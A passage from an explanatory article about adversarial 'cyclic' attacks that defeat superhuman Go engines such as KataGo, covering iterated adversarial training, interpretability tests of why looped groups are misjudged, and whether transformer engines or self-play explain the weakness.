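2. Train the victim further, with 18% of its games against the current adversary and the rest against itself, until it stops getting better at beating that adversary.
3. Freeze the new victim and train the adversary further against it.
4. Repeat from step 2.

After nine rounds, the researchers attacked the final network once more. It had lost little general strength in training. At 4,096 visits, it was about 107 rating points weaker than Latest but still far stronger than any person.

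In each round, the victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it faced, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even against such weak players. In the ninth round, it stayed around 97% throughout the victim's training. With very little search, the victim kept losing a substantial share of its games.

The later victims also beat all the earlier adversaries, and most later adversaries beat the earlier victims. So both sides built on their earlier training, and new defences did not reopen old vulnerabilities. The victim's training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped prevent this.

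Every adversary in the series attacked a loop, but the loops differed. In the first round, the adversary put a small living group inside the loop. In the second, it made that group very large. In the fourth through sixth, the adversary first claimed territory and let the victim break in, which cut off some of the adversary's stones and formed a loop around them. In the next two rounds, the loop had kos inside it. In the last attack, the adversary built a diamond of four stones around an empty point, the victim surrounded the diamond with a square, and the adversary surrounded the square. Tseng and colleagues consider all of these attacks about equally easy for a person to handle, because the person can usually just capture the group inside before it is too late.

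Wu doubts that the particular variants mean much. Fights over loops can differ in size, eyes, liberties, kos and the state of the group inside, which makes for an enormous number of combinations. An adversary that finds one that works gains little by trying others. On this view, nine rounds had fixed nine weaknesses and left a great many more.

The final attack and two separate ones gave these results against the nine-round network:

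| Adversary | Total GPU-days | Share of victim's computation | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | 7,337 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| atari-adversary | 1,401 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| stall-adversary | 2,434 | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The ninth-round adversary had faced all the earlier victims in turn, but an outside attacker wouldn't have had access to those victims. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained the other two adversaries directly against the final network.

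Atari-adversary started from the same early checkpoint as gift-adversary. It gets the victim to build a large loop held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two empty points between the pairs, the owner plays on the other and stays connected, so players consider the joint a strong shape.

The adversary surrounds the loop while leaving many of its own stones in atari. In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, it then threatened to split the joints. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, using up a liberty of the whole group each time. At move 222 it made the fatal mistake, and the adversary captured everything on the next move. The victim could have saved itself by capturing one of the stones in atari. The attack closely resembles what the original adversary was doing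 when the team took the checkpoint, before that adversary came to rely on loops.

Training stall-adversary started from the finished cyclic-adversary and took only 211 more GPU-days. Stall-adversary begins by passing several times, and in one sample game it played its first stone at move 9. Nobody knows what the passes achieve. A victim playing White could pass in reply and win immediately on komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Turning that setting off defeats the attack when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that training the adversary with the setting off would have produced a different attack.

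These two adversaries show that a new adversary can be trained with little compute to beat the nine-round network at superhuman settings. The table's compute figure for the victim includes the training of the adversaries it practised against. Without that training, atari-adversary's compute would rise only to about 6% of the victim's.

The defence did some good. Neither new adversary won more than 5% of its games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary won 97% against Latest at that setting. Both had stopped improving by the end of training, but they might have improved with more, since the original adversary also made little progress for a long time before its win rate suddenly rose. The ninth-round adversary, trained against searches of at most 512 visits, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so some traps still work against a deep search.

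The ninth-round adversary also beat KataGo's official December 2023 network, which it had never played, in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. That network had trained on cyclic positions collected by hand, while the adversary had learned against a victim trained quite differently. The two training methods evidently left some of the same weaknesses.

The compute required is the main obstacle to running many more rounds. Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger collection of attacks might eventually be enough, if someone finds a faster way to produce them. The experiment does not show how large that collection would have to be.

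### Whether current networks still lose

There appears to be no published test of a cyclic attack on any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. The first of a series of larger, stronger networks came out that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because it would not run in their modified version of KataGo without more engineering work.

KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) and the earlier release notes back to August 2024 do not mention looped groups, but they describe two changes relevant to the older weaknesses. Since April 2025, KataGo's search by default examines both passing and playing on whenever a pass would end the game, provided it has enough visits. This addresses the kind of mistake behind the passing attack. A feature added in October 2025 is for people analysing games. If they step forward through a variation until KataGo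 finds a move it had missed, KataGo can use that finding when they step back. This could help someone study how a looped group was lost, but the feature is off by default.

According to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained networks, training on "certain blind spot" problems was continuing through 2025, so a privately tuned network from late 2024 might not keep up with the fixes. The blind spots are not identified on the page. Fights over a loop usually involve very large groups and capturing races, and according to the same page, neural networks in Go are already weak in such positions relative to their general strength.

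Current networks have had far more opportunity to learn how to play cyclic positions. The May 2024 network had about 4.3 billion rows of training data, of which 1.26 billion came after the cyclic training began. By November 2026, the strongest network on KataGo's training site had 6.5 billion rows. If cyclic positions kept the same share of the games, it has trained on nearly three times as many of them as the May 2024 network had. KataGo has also switched to transformers, but that alone may not help, because a transformer-based engine that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to a cyclic attack.

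KataGo's training on loops more than quadrupled between May 2023 and May 2024, yet the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits was 47% against the May 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network. More training since then could have made the attack much rarer or limited it to shallow searches. Given those results, it would still be surprising if a newly trained adversary found no weakness in the networks of 2026, but somebody would have to train one to find out.

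## What the misjudgments show about the engines' learned concepts

When KataGo loses to the cyclic attack, it usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured this error over whole games by giving each forecast by Latest, at 4,096 visits, a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual result. A forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 whoever wins, and a forecast of 99% for the eventual loser gets 4.61.

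In games that the adversary won, the average penalty was higher for most of the game than in KataGo's games against itself, and fell to about the same level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. The adversary's own estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

KataGo can misforecast a game even when it judges the board correctly, though. In the game Pelrine annotated, KataGo was winning until its one decisive mistake at move 189. Its value head learned to predict the results of games between two copies of KataGo, which would rarely play out this attack. So a forecast of 99% at move 100 may assess the position correctly and fail only to account for KataGo's later mistake. The adversary's estimates allow for such mistakes because it learned from games in which KataGo makes them.

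### Breaking the loop with one stone

Positions in which the looped group is already dead give a cleaner test, because any confidence in the group is a mistake about the board. Wang and colleagues made four pairs of boards, and the two boards in each pair differ by only one or two stones. In three pairs, only one board has a closed loop. In the fourth, a control, the loop is broken on both boards.

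| Source of the pair | Change | Looped group |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, with few moves left to play | Two neighbouring stones swap colours | Dead on both boards |
| A game between one of the authors and KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead on both boards |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | One stone moves over by one point | Alive on both boards |
| The same game, with the loop already broken | The most recent move is different | No loop on either board |

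In the hand-built pair, the swap doesn't affect the score, the best next moves, or the liberties and status of any group. In the second pair, the score changes by at most one point. Yet many of KataGo's networks evaluate the two boards in each pair very differently. Since the group is dead on both boards, at most one of the two evaluations can be right.

Wu has done a similar test by hand. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he describes three arrangements in which one group surrounds another. In one of them, the surrounding group links back to itself. In the other two, he broke the loop with a crosscut, which is a square of four stones with each colour on one diagonal:

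```
B W
W B
```

A crosscut in the surrounding stones breaks the ring, because neither colour connects through it, but the group inside still can't get out. KataGo consistently misjudged the closed ring and judged the two broken ones correctly. The result was the same whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

Wu was replying to the post's author, who doubted that loops alone could explain the error because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu's edits are a good answer to this because they remove the error while leaving the surrounded group and the liberties in place.

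The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because KataGo also seems to misjudge loops with one stone missing. This is understandable, since a good player already treats the stones on either side of a gap as connected if their owner can fill it at any time. The owner can't do this if an enemy stone occupies that point in the ring.

### Two channels in layer 26

Wang and colleagues then looked for where in the network the error arises. Each layer of Latest has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. The team compared activations across networks and boards, always without search.

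The team compared nine versions of the network from the same training run, roughly equally spaced, with Latest in the middle. Only the last two had trained on cyclic positions. The team ran all nine on the closed-loop board from the author's game and measured how far each one's activations differed from Latest's, relative to the largest activation in the layer. The networks hardly differed up to about layer 11. After that, the newest network's activations gradually diverged from the rest, clearly from about layer 16 and most strongly from layers 21 and 22. When the team first averaged each channel over the board, both networks trained on cyclic positions differed from the others after layer 21.

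The versions without the new training were separated by just as many ordinary training steps, so the gap probably comes from the cyclic positions. Wang and colleagues infer that the misjudgment happens in the later layers. However, they ran this comparison on only one board. A fuller test would include ordinary positions, to check whether the retrained networks also differ from Latest there.

In layer 26, two or three channels stood out, especially M4 and K15. Their activations differed over the whole board between Latest and the newest network. They also stood out when the team compared a closed loop with a broken one using only Latest, both in the author's game and on the hand-built board. They differed less when the looped group was alive. They showed no unusual difference in the control pair, so they were not reacting to just any small change.

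The same pattern would appear whether M4 and K15 detected loops or carried the network's estimate of who is winning. Such an estimate would apply to the whole board, and its sign could depend on whose turn it is, as the sign of these activations does. Breaking the loop could change the estimate, but would change it less when the group is safe anyway. Wang and colleagues say that the two channels may not be the root cause, because the networks begin to differ in earlier layers.

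Nobody in the study altered the channels to see what would happen. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains why this matters, using research on a network that predicts legal moves in Othello. Researchers could recover the position of the pieces from the network's activations, which showed that the activations contained this information. When they changed the activations but not the input, the predicted moves changed to fit the board the new activations represented, which was much stronger evidence that the network uses the information.

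The equivalent experiment on KataGo would be to run the network on a closed loop while overwriting channels M4 and K15 with their values from the broken loop. If KataGo then judged the dead group correctly, the two channels would at least carry the error. But overwriting an estimate of who is winning would have the same effect, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment on earlier layers until they found the first one where overwriting corrects the judgment.

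### Counting the same liberties again

Wu's explanation is that the network counts a loop's liberties more than once. KataGo used a convolutional network in these experiments, the type that passes information from each point to its neighbours, layer by layer, and Wu compares this to a game of telephone. A network could easily learn to count liberties like this:

1. Each stone counts the empty points next to it.
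2. It adds the number reported by its neighbour on one side, and passes the total to its neighbour on the other side.
3. It does the same in every direction along the group. Enemy stones pass nothing on.

In Wu's example, a stone with one liberty to the north receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and passes a count of four to its western neighbour. This works on any group whose branches all end, because the count includes each liberty once, but on a ring the messages keep circulating.

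The table uses made-up numbers to compare a message traveling around a ring of 12 stones with one traveling along a straight row of 12 stones. The ring encloses a two-by-two space, and both groups have three liberties left.

| Stones passed | Tally on the ring | Tally on the straight row |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 (end of the row) |
| 24 | 6 | – |
| 36 | 9 | – |

If a message moved one stone per block, it could circle the loop just over three times in the 40 blocks of Latest, or fewer times if the loop were longer. But messages travel in both directions, so a stone that adds up the messages arriving from both sides would count every liberty twice after a single lap.

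Programmers make the same mistake when their code follows connected points without recording which ones it has visited. This is easy to fix in ordinary code, but a convolutional network would have to carry the record along with its messages, which takes up capacity and is harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are not a problem because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such shapes come up constantly.

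Large loops are so rare that the better method would bring little benefit. Wu estimates that fewer than one natural game in 1,000 contains a large loop that is not safe for some other reason. A notable case comes up among top professionals every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Even when a large loop does appear, the mistake often makes no difference because the group is alive anyway, as Wu explains in a post quoted under his username, lightvector, in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. Players call an eye false if the stones around it are not all connected, since the opponent can usually threaten to capture some of them and force the owner to fill the eye. In a loop, these stones may be connected the long way round, so eyes that look false can be real. A network that overrates the group is then correct to evaluate it as alive, though for the wrong reason.

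Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right, but had no explicit evidence of what happens inside the network. The edited positions fit the explanation well and show that the loop matters, but they don't show how the network processes it.

#### The liberty counts in KataGo's input

One objection is that KataGo does not need to count liberties, because its input already marks whether a group has one, two or three. In the illustration, the input would already give the correct count of three.

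This weakens the simplest version of the explanation but doesn't refute it. The input only counts liberties up to three, and many of the loops can no longer escape while they still have several. In one of Pelrine's games against the bot JBXKata005, the bot's loop was already trapped at move 189 with a number of liberties left, and Pelrine captured it nearly 50 moves later. The liberty counts also don't include how many eyes the group has or how many liberties it could gain. Wu's forum version of the explanation accounts for this, since in it the network counts eyes as well as liberties.

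If KataGo overcounts liberties only when a group has more than three, its confidence should collapse when the loop is down to its last few, and this is roughly what happens. But its search also finds the capture at about that time, which could explain the collapse by itself. A correct count doesn't always prevent mistakes, either. An earlier version of the adversary mostly attacked groups without a loop, and when Latest played without search, the adversary often got Latest to fill one of a large group's last two liberties.

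The network may also lack a single counting procedure. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, mentions research in which networks did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general method. If KataGo judges groups in a similar way, it could have separate rules for different shapes, and several of those rules could fail on loops. This would help explain why training against one kind of loop protected it so poorly against others. Wu also noticed early in the retraining that some loops were harder for KataGo to learn than others.

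### An engine that does not rely on convolution

If the weakness comes from passing information between neighbours, a transformer might not have it, because any part of the board can draw on information from any other part within a single layer. Wu said that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better and that it could go either way.

Tseng and colleagues trained one to find out. They replaced the convolutional body of KataGo's network with a 16-layer transformer that divides the board into two-by-two patches, and kept KataGo's output layers. It learned only from games played by their own transformers, so it could not have picked up the error by imitating KataGo. They began with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 and 16 layers, each time starting the larger network on the games of the smaller ones. They put the cost at 563 V100 GPU-days, less than 3% of their estimate for Latest.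 (The actual training took 1,247, because they ran it with a slower number format than necessary.)

On the rating scale used for Latest, the new engine was rated 3863 with 32,768 visits and 3974 with 65,536. The highest rating any human had reached was 3877. Latest passes the best human at around 128 visits, so the new engine needed far more search to reach that level. On the KGS server, it rose to ninth place while playing 1,000 ranked games, mostly against people who had handicap stones.

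The team also paid two professionals to play the transformer engine at 65,536 visits, and *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the games. The engine beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points. Ryan Li, a 4-dan, beat it after gaining a large advantage with the Flying Dagger opening. KataGo had learned this opening from specially prepared positions that the transformer never saw. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch, and the engine won by 4 points.

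#### It loses to the cyclic attack too

Without further training, the original cyclic-adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer engine at 512 visits. That is close to its results against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and far higher than such a weak player would be expected to achieve. After more training against the transformer engine, the adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits.

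In one of those games, the engine captured the group inside its loop at move 255, which would normally have ended the danger. The adversary then built a new group in the same space. By move 283 the engine could no longer save the loop, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine also beat the engine by hand at 65,536 visits. Of the later attacks he copied, this was the easiest to carry out.

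The extra training for the attack took 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of what the engine itself had needed. Counted from the beginning, the adversary's training used 4.7 times as much compute as the engine's. An attacker with that much compute could have trained a stronger engine instead. But for explaining what causes the weakness, the amount of compute matters much less than how the adversary won.

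The 16-layer transformer lost to the adversary on 13-by-13 boards, about as small as the boards on which Latest loses. It should have done much better on small boards if its problem were having too few layers to follow a loop across a large one. Tseng and colleagues also built an 11-by-11 position in which Black is winning. In ten trials at 512 visits, the engine gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. Changing one stone to break the loop cut this to 1.7%. With the loop intact and 2,048 visits, the engine's estimate of White's chance fell to 6.5%, so more search corrected the error in this case.

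For comparison, the team trained a small convolutional engine in much the same way. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this engine, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both engines became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. The convolutional engine became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests the transformer may be slightly harder to exploit than a convolutional network of equal strength.

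Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve it. An engine can have the weakness without a convolutional body, but convolution may still contribute to KataGo's error, because different networks could make the same mistake for different reasons. A transformer can use information from anywhere on the board, but it still has to learn which stones belong to the same group, and it may learn a shortcut for that too.

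#### Mixing the two designs

The type of network seems to affect how severe the error is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary ten-block convolutional network with one in which three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human amateurs and were then tested on 24 games provided by Wang and colleagues.

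The mixed network's mean squared error on looped groups was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional one. The paper's "attack probability" fell from 70% to 24%. The mixed network also read ladders more accurately, at 80% compared with 59%, so it is probably better at connecting distant parts of the board in general.

An error of 1.07 is still poor. Engines of this type usually value positions from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If that scale applies here, a network that rated every position as even would have an error of 1. The mixed network did about as well as that, and the convolutional network was confidently wrong on average.

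### Self-play and rare positions

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses. If KataGo misjudges a loop as safe, the copy playing the other side does too, so its search rarely explores moves that would surround the loop. The loop survives because the opponent doesn't attack it, its owner wins, and training on that result reinforces the mistake.

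All the engines known to lose to the attack learned from self-play. Once some of KataGo's training games began with a loop already on the board, Wu reported that its evaluation of many such positions had changed dramatically within two months. The network was evidently capable of judging those loops better but had lacked examples of them.

Ju and colleagues trained two networks on human games, and the convolutional one still misjudged loops badly, which is evidence that self-play is not the only cause. Both networks were far smaller than Latest, so general weakness might explain part of the error. But large loops are rare in human games too, and that rarity may matter more than whether humans or engines played the games.

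A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that the network's design and its training could both be at fault. A network that cannot recognise loops in general could still learn to treat them as dangerous in the top left corner, where the adversary has been making them. If the adversary then moved to the top right, the network could learn the danger there but forget the first lesson, and this cycle could continue around the board indefinitely.

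In the nine rounds of attack and defence run by Tseng and colleagues, the adversary kept finding loops that worked, as the commenter would expect. But the later victims still beat the earlier adversaries, so they had retained what they learned and were failing to generalise it to new attacks.

Researchers could test whether self-play or the rarity of loops in training causes the misjudgments by keeping the network the same and varying the opponents. Tseng and colleagues mention methods that train a program against a varied population of strategies, in which the attack might arise on its own. If an engine trained that way encountered many loops and still misjudged them, self-play would be a less likely cause.

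The opposite experiment would keep self-play but make loops common. A user in the *Ars Technica* thread suggested training KataGo on toroidal Go, in which opposite edges of the board are joined and looped groups come up more often. If an engine learned to judge loops correctly there by playing only itself, that would be strong evidence that rarity is the main problem. KataGo's retraining is a small version of this experiment. KataGo learned to judge many of the loops it practised on, but new adversaries found others that it misjudged.

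### What it would mean for KataGo to know life and death

In ordinary games, KataGo is better than any human at judging which groups will live, but on large loops it can do worse than someone who has played for a few months. Whether it has learned the concept of a living group imperfectly or has learned a different concept is partly a question of definition, and Wu's comments make the question fairly precise.

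He describes two ways to measure a group's liberties. The first, here called the distinct count, is the number of different empty points next to the group. The second, the walking count, adds up the empty points beside each stone while moving from neighbour to neighbour within the group, never turning straight back. It also subtracts something when the group touches an empty point from several sides. The distinct count is more elegant mathematically, but the walking count is easier to compute because it doesn't require keeping track of the stones already visited.

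The two counts agree on almost every group in normal play, so the training games do little to favor the distinct count. Wu guesses that KataGo learned something like the walking count. On the ring of 12 stones, the walking count keeps growing the longer it runs, even though the distinct count stays at 3.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a concept in a game-playing network as a rule that assigns every position, or part of one, to a class. By that definition the two counts are different concepts, because they give different results for rings, and if Wu is right, KataGo has fully learned a concept that players don't use.

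Some commenters on the post connected this to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learners will arrive at the same concepts because some ways of dividing up the world are much easier to find than others. One saw KataGo as evidence against the hypothesis, because liberties are a very clear concept in a game with very simple rules, yet a superhuman program had apparently learned a similar but different concept. Another replied that KataGo had almost learned the right concept, and that training it to be more robust would probably bring it closer.

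Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs easily learn to recognise a loop, while the engines still did not do so reliably after being retrained on many games in which a loop decided the result.

A person who had been using the walking count would probably drop it after seeing one ring captured, because people know that liberties are the points an opponent has to fill to capture a group. KataGo also contains that rule, but in the ordinary code that removes captured stones, which works just as well on loops. The network has only had to predict what follows from the rule. When the search goes deep enough to reach the capture, the code corrects the network's prediction. This is why KataGo can evaluate a group as certainly safe and, two moves later, as certainly lost.

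#### Looking for the concept inside the network

Researchers usually search for concepts with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) collected 10,000 annotated Go games to search Go-playing networks for ideas that players talk about, such as cuts, eyes and ladders.

To find out which liberty count KataGo uses, researchers would need to test a probe for liberties on large loops, where the two counts differ. A probe trained and tested on ordinary games could score almost perfectly whichever count the network uses, because the two agree on nearly every group.

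Even a successful probe might extract a concept that the network never uses as such. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sceptic's objection that compares a network to a climate model. An observer can find jet streams in a climate model, but nobody would say that the model understands them. This objection is another reason to change the activations and see whether KataGo's evaluation changes too.

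There has been little work of this kind on Go engines. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Haoxing Du's earlier research on Leela Zero used the logit lens, which shows what a network would answer if it stopped at an intermediate layer. That research measured only how far the answers differed from one another.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) ask a language model to write short programs that each check a board for some feature. They keep the features that appear more often in winning positions than in losing ones, and use them to explain why an engine prefers one move to another. They developed the method on chess and also applied it to Go. They state that it does not measure the engine's internal reasoning.

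Press and Golubev's test for bad explanations is useful here. In one chess example, every good position shown had a black pawn on a particular square and none of the bad ones did, but the pawn had little to do with who was better. They catch such features by testing them on boards that closely resemble the good ones but lack the advantage. The boards with closed and broken loops test KataGo in the same way. Its method of judging groups works on the usual examples but fails when one stone changes.

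Du said in the discussion of the post that she had not studied the cyclic attack, and that a group looking into a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress. But she thought it was probably not that hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried to find out why it works on KataGo or Leela Zero.
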